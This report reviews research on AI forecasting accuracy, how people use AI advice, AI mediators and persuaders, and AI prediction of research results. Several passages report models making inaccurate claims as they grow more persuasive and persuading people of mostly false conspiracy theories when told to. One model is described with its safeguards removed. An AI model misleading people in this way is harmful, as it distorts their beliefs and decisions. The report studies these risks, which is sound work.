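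Overall accuracy on a very large sample of short-range questions can hide errors in important areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. These were collective forecasts, not AI ones, but many AI forecasters start from such forecasts and could reproduce their bias.

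### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI itself have a poor record, mostly because they underestimate its progress. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. He cites this as an example of how forecasters underestimate AI every year, and points to a long list of other failures compiled by the writer Benjamin Todd.

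Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that there is a real problem. Events with a 5% chance should sometimes happen, and a list of failures doesn't show how often forecasters fail unless someone also counts the successes. The failures are also related. A forecaster who misjudges the general pace of AI will be wrong about mathematics, programming and biology at the same time, so ten bad forecasts may reflect a single mistake. That makes the record weaker evidence of incompetence, but it doesn't help anyone who relies on the forecasts, because they all fail together.

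One likely cause is the habit of favouring the status quo, which serves forecasters well on other topics because most things change little. About two-thirds of FutureEval's yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 resolved as No. A model that follows Metaculus's instruction to favour the status quo will do well on those questions but badly on AI progress, because the technology keeps changing so much. Nobody seems to have tested whether removing the instruction makes forecasts of AI progress more accurate, though the experiment would be easy to run.

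AI forecasting has improved faster than many forecasters expected. In a survey of its expert panel, LEAP, published in February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Five months later, several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. The institute's own projection from October 2025 was more accurate. It extended the existing trend in a straight line and gave a date of November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

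The later dates could still turn out to be right, because AI has drawn level but is not yet ahead. Many of those surveyed also said that an early win would not mean much. They noted that AI has an advantage on questions with plenty of data, and one observed that, with enough attempts, some system would pass the mark by chance. FutureEval makes these doubts less persuasive, because its bots also caught up with live professionals, on questions written by people.

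### Whether accuracy settles the argument about long-run risk

Months of structured argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hardly brought superforecasters and AI specialists closer together on the danger from AI, though their agreement would have been valuable evidence. From June to October 2022, 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in the relevant fields, forecast the threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They made forecasts alone, debated them in teams and then read other teams' arguments, with rewards for both accuracy and persuasion. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

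By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. The specialists did better on the mathematics olympiad question, where they gave what happened a probability of 8.6%, which is low but nearly four times the superforecasters' figure. Overall, the two groups' records give little reason to prefer either group's view of extinction risk.

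Forecasting together can change minds on other subjects. Harford notes that Tetlock and two colleagues found that taking part in tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A plausible explanation for the difference is that people who forecast elections soon find out who was right. An AI forecaster's long-range predictions can't be checked soon either. If one with an excellent record on six-month questions put the chance of extinction at 1%, each side could reasonably reply that the record comes from a different kind of question. Forethought's hope that rival powers might come to share an AI forecaster's expectations is therefore more realistic for the next few months than for the rest of the century.

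### Which safety decisions the tools can inform

Whether accurate forecasters help with safety depends on which questions the people responsible for safety need to answer. Only some of these questions are much like those in tournaments.

| Example of a question | What makes it easy or hard | Evidence on AI forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will this AI bill pass by March? | Short-range, with public evidence | About as accurate as professionals on similar questions |
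| Will any model be able to do a given dangerous task by next year? | Depends on the pace of AI | Recent forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too low |
| Would a licensing law reduce accidents? | Causal | No good measurements yet |
| Will this model help someone cause a mass-casualty attack? | Rare, with partly secret evidence | Tournaments cannot measure it |

The tools do best on the first kind of question. This helps campaigners, officials and safety researchers who plan around laws and elections, but it helps traders at least as much, since their questions are mostly of this kind. A government deciding whether to restrict a new model needs answers to the other questions. De Neufville argues that people making any decision need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change that, as well as its probability. He expects AI to help because it can answer a long series of follow-up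 questions that would take human forecasters weeks. But tournaments score only the final probabilities, so they do not show whether the explanations are right.

Underestimating AI progress is a particular problem for safety. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 20 months, a trusted forecaster predicts 30, and a law to restrict it takes 22 months to pass. A legislature that began at once would finish two months late. If it believed the forecast, it might wait eight months to start and finish ten months late.

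A consistent error is easier to correct than a random one. Users could shift forecasts of AI progress to earlier dates, much as bot makers use Platt scaling to correct for underconfidence. But Platt scaling relies on hundreds of scored forecasts, while the record on major AI milestones is short and many of its errors share a cause. A correction based on the surprises of 2025 and 2026 would also make forecasts worse if progress slowed.

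## Experiments on people who take advice from AI

AI forecasters working alone are now about as accurate as superforecasters, but people still decide what to do with the forecasts. Researchers can measure how well people use AI advice by giving an AI adviser to some of them at random and comparing their results with everyone else's. The same experiments show whether the advice mostly helps people who were doing badly or people who were already doing well.

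### Forecasting with an assistant

In November 2023, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) asked 991 people to predict six quantities for the end of December, such as the dollar's exchange rate with the rouble and the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that month. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar things had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

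Compared with the control group, people who used the careful assistant made average errors that were 24% smaller, and people who used the biased one made errors that were 28% smaller. The difference could easily be due to chance. This is strange, because the biased assistant's own predictions were worse on all six questions. When the researchers asked it directly, its figure for migrants was nearly six times too high, while the careful assistant's was 20% too high.

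Most of the puzzle comes from a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which some participants seem to have confused with the price of a bitcoin. The biased assistant steered people towards much larger numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the results, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the original one. Even poor advice probably helps someone who has no idea whether the answer is in the thousands or the millions. Every participant had some kind of AI, so the experiment does not show how much better they did than people without it.

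Schoenegger and colleagues expected weaker forecasters to gain most, but the weaker and stronger halves of the group gained about equally. However, they judged each person's skill from only three quick questions, and the margin of error was wide. With the careful assistant, the two halves' gains could have differed by more than 50% of the average gain without the experiment detecting it.

The experiment also suggests that an assistant can help individuals while making the group less accurate. With the Bitcoin question again left out, people with the biased assistant had smaller errors than the control group (0.47 against 0.67, on a scale that makes the questions comparable), but their median forecast had a larger error than the control group's (0.28 against 0.15). This is probably because the control group's errors fell on both sides of the truth and partly cancelled out, while the biased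 assistant pushed its users in the same direction. The finding is tentative because it rests on five questions, and when all six are included, the biased assistant's users had the most accurate median of the three groups.

Switching between AI companies may not restore the lost variety. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. If k forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the squared error by about r + (1 − r)/k. Averaging these three models would therefore remove only about 15% of the squared error. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people forecasting on Metaculus. But that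 test compared forecasts from before ChatGPT's launch with forecasts from a few months after it, and had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

As models improve, the person's contribution becomes less clear. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had students and other adults in Berkeley, California, forecast Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own forecast. Some teams had no AI, and the others used one of four models.

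| Source of the forecasts | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly copied the AI | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Overall, the 42 people with AI had an average score of about 0.136, hardly better than people without it and more than twice as bad as the AI alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess they already had would have done better by answering 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used it to strengthen their first opinion instead of challenging it. If leaders do the same, this is a problem for Finnveden's argument that better advice would prevent "unforced errors", because a leader who underestimates the danger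 of AI already has an opinion and would use the AI to strengthen it.

General intelligence predicted accuracy among people working alone but not among those using AI, who did better if they were good at seeing other people's perspectives. The people who reasoned back and forth with the AI also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. These results come from a small pilot in which Ming sorted people into styles afterwards, based on how they had worked. Results from nine people in teams of three are also not independent of one another.

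### Advice to small businesses in Kenya

A business owner who wants more customers can't check advice against a list of right answers. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 Kenyan owners of businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. In 2023 the researchers gave 322 owners, chosen at random, a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and gave the others a training guide. Only one owner mentioned the guide when describing later changes to the business. Owners with the adviser could ask it anything, and it usually answered with three to five suggestions. The owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over the next two months.

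On average, the adviser made almost no difference. Among owners whose businesses had been in the top half beforehand, those with the adviser did about 15% better than those without it, while in the bottom half, those with it did about 8% worse. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and is more cautious about the gain. That caution is justified, because the evidence that the adviser helped is weaker than the evidence that it did harm. After correcting for the number of tests, Otis and colleagues give a p-value of 0.09 for the stronger owners' gain and 0.02 for the weaker owners' loss.

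Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. A program trained to guess from an owner's questions which group they belonged to did no better than chance. The difference seems to lie in which suggestions they adopted. When describing recent changes, 39% of weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised this share by about 12 percentage points. A discount loses money unless it brings in enough extra customers. Stronger owners were more likely to find changes that suited their own business. One began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a different source of power for blackouts.

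The researchers found the split first, then developed this explanation by analysing the owners' descriptions. They did not randomise which advice anyone followed. Savings may also matter, as well as judgement. An owner with no savings can cut prices but may be unable to buy gaming accessories, even if buying them looks like a good idea.

### When advice narrows gaps and when it widens them

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helped the weakest workers most. The Kenyan experiment's researchers attribute this to narrow tasks, such as drafting an email, for which people can use the AI's answer almost unchanged (*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). If an AI writes emails worth 70 points out of 100, a worker who used to score 50 gains 20 points by copying them, and one who scored 65 gains 5. A worker who scored 80 has no reason to copy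 them.

Diagnosis can follow the same pattern because a patient either has a disease or does not. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a list of possible diagnoses generated by AI helped less experienced physicians identify rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. The less experienced physicians gained much less when the model's answers were biased.

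On open-ended tasks, people have to choose among suggestions of mixed quality, so the same advice can widen the gap between those who choose well and those who choose badly. Suppose half of an adviser's ideas would raise a shop's profits by 10% and half would lower them by 10%. An owner who picks a good idea with probability q can expect profits to change by 10% × (2q − 1). An owner who chooses well 80% of the time gains 6% on average, and one who picks at random gains nothing. An owner who prefers familiar ideas that do not fit the shop, and so chooses well only 30% of the time, loses 4% on average.

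If nine in ten of the ideas were good, an owner who picked at random would gain 8%, compared with 10% for one who always chose well. More capable AI advisers might therefore narrow the gap between stronger and weaker users even on open-ended tasks, and the harm to weaker owners in Kenya may partly reflect the limits of a 2023 model. But whether a discount is a good idea also depends on the shop's costs and competitors. Someone still has to give that information to a more capable model, and an inexperienced owner may not know which details matter.

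### Following wrong advice

People may follow an adviser's wrong answer even when a right one exists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy more among the least experienced radiologists than among the most experienced. The least experienced rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

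Training people to use AI does not seem to stop bad advice from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians had already been trained in AI and were free to ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical innovation, half of them saw correct suggestions on six cases, while the other half saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with correct suggestions and 73.3% with the errors. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. Both groups had access to AI, so this comparison cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without it.

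Experimenters plant far more errors than a good tool would make. The figures for the least experienced radiologists imply that they would be about 77% accurate overall with an adviser that was wrong 5% of the time, compared with 62% at the experiment's error rate of 30%. Following a reliable adviser is often sensible, and people can also do worse by refusing good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. But people who routinely trust an adviser may have stopped checking its advice by the time they meet the rare case in which a mistake is disastrous.

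### Losing the skill to check

People can correct an adviser's mistakes only if they keep the skill to notice them. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people on fractions and reading comprehension. In the first, people who had solved fraction problems with GPT-5's help later got 57% right without it, compared with 74% for people who had never had help. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the AI's help could have kept weak participants from being excluded.

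The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the help began. Its 585 participants solved 11 problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had been given help got 71% of the last three right, and the others got 77%. People who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so less motivated people may have asked for answers more often. Nobody earned more for being right, so they had little reason to keep trying once the help disappeared. Missing a quarter of an hour of practice also differs from an expert losing skill over several years.

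The main evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study included only 19 doctors and did not assign AI at random, and the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

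A tool that withholds answers might protect people's skills, but they may not want it. Ming gave 30 other people a model that asked questions instead of answering them. A larger share reasoned back and forth with it than in the main experiment, but those who would otherwise have copied its answers did no better than people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10, so a company that sells assistants has little reason to offer that version by default.

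### Officials, managers and executives

Trials with officials and managers are fewer, and their results are mixed. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, tested generative AI on staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. It improved the quality of their answers by 17% on a task of understanding documents but did not help consistently across tasks. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 British and American adults on four common biases, such as continuing with a bad project because of money already spent. AI advice reduced some biases, depending on how the researchers designed and presented it.

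More accurate forecasts do not always lead to better results for the organisation that uses them. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises a field study of bakeries in which AI made forecasts of the next day's sales more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. Whether the bakeries were better off overall depends on the cost of making a loaf and the value of a missed customer, which forecasting scores do not include.

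None of these trials measured catastrophic risk, and few involved people who run large institutions. Most participants were students, online volunteers, physicians or the owners of very small firms. Ministers and heads of frontier developers have expert staff to filter advice, which might prevent the mistakes seen in Kenya. But they also have stronger prior opinions and more to lose by changing them, so they might act more like the people in Ming's pilot who sought confirmation.

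If the Kenyan pattern holds for AI policy, open-ended advice will most help people who can already tell good suggestions from bad ones. On technical questions about AI, many of those people work for frontier developers. A small regulator might receive the same two dozen ideas for testing a new model as a developer would, but adopt the ones that sound most familiar. Researchers could test this by asking staff at regulators and developers to review safety plans with planted flaws, and counting how many flaws each group finds with and without the same AI adviser.

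## Experiments on AI in group discussion and persuasion

Cabinets, company boards and parliaments make decisions in groups, so good advice to one member may achieve little unless the others accept it. Researchers have tested AI in two relevant roles. A mediator or facilitator helps a group reach a conclusion without taking a side, while a persuader tries to change one person's mind. In either role, AI can lead people towards a mistake or away from one.

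### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, groups of about five people used it to discuss questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write a private paragraph giving their opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The program used these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election, under a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

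The participants ranked the best drafts themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner. The machine used the criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants ranked those too. They preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They also ranked revised statements higher when the machine had seen their criticisms than when it had not.

The researchers compared the machine with people by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to be the mediator. They trained these mediators and offered them a bonus for each statement the group liked best. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. That is a modest lead over amateurs, and the experiment did not test professional mediators. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled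 for length. Outside raters found them clearer, so the groups probably did not prefer them for being vague. The raters' scores for how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions did not differ significantly between the machine and the human mediators.

The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average change equals one such switch in every five discussions. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. However, opinions converged about as much when the group had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

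The statements gave minority views weight at least in proportion to their support. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and by the researchers' measure of where a statement lay between the two sides, their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still tended to shift toward the majority, which grew in about 30% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

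Critics object more to the goal than to the results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine built to maximise it may undermine what he valued. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data and the voting rule both contain choices about what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that technical fixes take the politics out of political problems. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls for AI that supports the human relationships in democratic debate. The machine's developers concede that private exchanges with a program lack the personal contact of a meeting.

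Part of the first objection can be answered. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what people accept for the sake of the conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could therefore record where a group agrees and where it disagrees, and set the agenda for its next meeting. But the machine chooses statements based on predictions of how much people will like them, and people may not like a frank account of their disagreements.

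Nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a field trial, which anyone planning to use the machine in public consultations would want to see. A later project, *Habermolt* (2026), observes that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives to deliberate for them. That would save time, but the people represented might not change their own minds at all.

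### When a group agrees on the wrong answer

The Habermas Machine experiments could measure agreement but not correctness, because questions such as whether 16-year-olds should vote have no answer key. The machine does not check facts, and its developers warn that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. They also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population, but without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, but the data cannot show whether either change was an improvement.

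Moving towards the majority helps only when the majority tends to be right. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. Their majority will be right about 68% of the time, so a mediator that brings everyone round to it improves the average answer. If the question is misleading and each person has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 32% of the time. The same mediator then makes the average answer worse, and nobody in the group still disagrees with the majority.

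Psychologists study such failures with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member of a group gets different facts and the group can find the best option only by pooling them. Two experiments have tested AI facilitators on these tasks, with conflicting results.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. In some groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds to draw people out and keep track of the pros and cons. The least active members of these groups contributed more as a result, and the groups shared more facts. But these groups chose no better than groups without help, and neither did groups with a human facilitator.

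Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose among three candidates for an academic job. Their AI facilitator used GPT-5 to judge, after each message, whether stepping in would help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt someone who had gone quiet, or speak up for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with a facilitator and 32.6% of those without. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

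The second facilitator had a newer model, better timing and smaller groups, and it argued against early agreement. But the members' starting opinions may matter more. In the job task, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the groups started out divided and had to talk. In the city task, everyone's facts pointed to the same wrong city. If this difference explains the conflicting results, facilitators help least when everybody begins with the same mistake. Finnveden's "unforced errors" could be of this kind if most people in a discussion underestimate the danger from AI. An experiment that changed only the starting opinions could test this explanation.

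Some of the improvement in the job task may also have come from members agreeing more often rather than judging the candidates better. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the odds of unanimity were more than four times as high with a facilitator. If two members were right and one was wrong, persuading the third would have turned a failure into a success. Consistent with this, the private facilitator raised the success rate as much as the shared one did, although its groups did not reveal significantly more of the facts that only one member knew about the best candidate.

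### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A persuader, unlike a neutral facilitator, can bring in evidence that nobody in the group has. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Over three rounds of conversation, the model tailored its evidence to each person's version of the theory, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect was still there two months later, and it also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The conversations also weakened belief in conspiracy theories they had not covered.

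In 2026 the journal Science attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had found that they applied their screening rules for participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues' corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a fall of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments. The finding therefore looks sound, although the researchers were careless with the original data.

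Later experiments extended this work to other beliefs. *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Conversations with AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than a bare statement that the claims were wrong did, and the firmest believers changed most. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a similar effect on much older ideas. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) describes new work in which chatbots countered theories that were still emerging.

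The models seem to persuade people mainly through the evidence they present. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. In the election experiments, arguments tailored to a person's values worked no better than arguments tailored to the information that person had cited. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that good evidence can correct powerful people's mistakes, but in all these experiments the researchers had told the model to argue for the side they knew to be right.

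### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Facts, or what look like facts, also persuade people on questions where neither side is simply right. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models persuaded 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a short message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

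Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than how developers trained and instructed them.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 |
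| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

For the third of these, the system generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could do the same, so persuasion does not require the largest models. The small benefit from personal information is also evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting their psychological profiles.

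Whatever made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When told to provide facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. With the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. That was a weak test, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

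*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare and to win. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points and the AI by 12.9. Eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the same AI did not help the debaters significantly. The AI normally answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

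The AI was also better at getting people to act. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a professional canvasser. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again after 5 to 10 months. One conversation could therefore decide a committee vote the same afternoon, but is unlikely to decide how somebody votes next year.

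### Whether the truth has an advantage

If AI persuaded people of true things much more easily than of false ones, making it widely available would tend to leave people better informed, whoever used it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told a model to argue for or against it. The researchers fact-checked the theories and judged about nine in ten to be false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

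| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

On average, the truth had no consistent advantage when the models were free to lie. In the first experiment, people rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger than the honest one's and trusted AI more afterward. People who already trusted AI were also easier to persuade in either direction, so one misleading model could make people easier for the next one to mislead. This would be a small example of the self-reinforcement that Forethought describes.

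Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the promotion effect by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Sometimes the model started to defend a theory, gathered real facts and ended up arguing against it. In the political experiments, by contrast, inaccurate claims persuaded no better than accurate ones. The difference is probably that there are plenty of true arguments for both sides of an ordinary policy dispute but few for a false theory. Some of the promotion effect remained because a model can also mislead with true facts that leave out the context, which checking each claim separately would not reveal.

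Debunking had larger effects than promotion on some other measures. In the first experiment, debunking shifted belief by at least 40 points in 16% of people, while promotion did so in only 7%. In the last, people wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking lowered the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points, but promotion raised it by fewer than 10 with any model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. Belief also fell below where it had started when the researchers told people that the AI had misled them and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Outside a laboratory, though, nobody who runs a deceptive chatbot will tell people that it misled them.

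If true and false arguments are equally persuasive, the net effect on beliefs depends on how many conversations each side can start. If every model kept to accurate arguments, as GPT-4o did, someone promoting conspiracy theories would need about 2.4 conversations to undo one debunking conversation (11.0 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 2.4). Developers can also build in stronger protections. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, so belief fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed to convince. But a propagandist can avoid these protections by training an open model.

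They also rely on the developer's judgement of what is true. This is more worrying when the claim is that the developer's next model is dangerous than when it is that the Earth is flat, because the company has a stake in the answer and the evidence is disputed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, power could pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

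People could protect themselves if they noticed which advisers were usually right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this using questions about science, logic and probability with known answers. In the first experiment, students discussed five questions with GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each. On the last question, always one they had felt unsure about, the model argued against their answer. It persuaded 95% of the students it had advised correctly on the first four questions and 61% of those it had misled on all four. It was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. Across the four experiments, arguments for the correct answer were more persuasive only when people were already very confident of their position.

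Without feedback, the students did not learn whom to trust. A consistently wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one. Even with feedback, they could not tell whether a bad adviser was mistaken or deceiving them. If an AI persuades someone that a new model is safe or unsafe, that person may get no feedback until it is too late to change the decision.

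## Measured effects on AI research, including the prediction of research results

Testing an idea in AI research may take a lot of time and computing power. In one study, specialists spent an average of 103 hours trying out each new idea for prompting language models. A forecaster that identified the failures before testing would save computing power and much of that time. Studying such forecasters is therefore the most direct way to test the worry that better prediction brings powerful AI sooner.

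### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a system that reads descriptions of two ideas with the same goal and predicts which will score better on a set of standard tests. For example, the ideas might be two jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and the tests would measure how often each succeeds.

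The researchers took pairs of ideas from papers at leading AI conferences. A language model summarised each idea without its results, and the idea that had done better on more of the tests counted as the right answer. The researchers used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 newer pairs for checking the forecaster. Every newer pair had at least one idea published after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of the underlying model, GPT-4.1.

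The forecaster searches for older papers on similar ideas, summarises them and discards the irrelevant ones. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the 6,000 pairs then picks the winner. It was correct on 77% of the newer pairs. Without the training, GPT-4.1 was correct on 52%, and other leading models of the time did about as badly, even with the same search. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted a model as wrong unless it chose the same idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored only 25%, so the untrained models that scored near 50% may have had some knowledge but answered very inconsistently.

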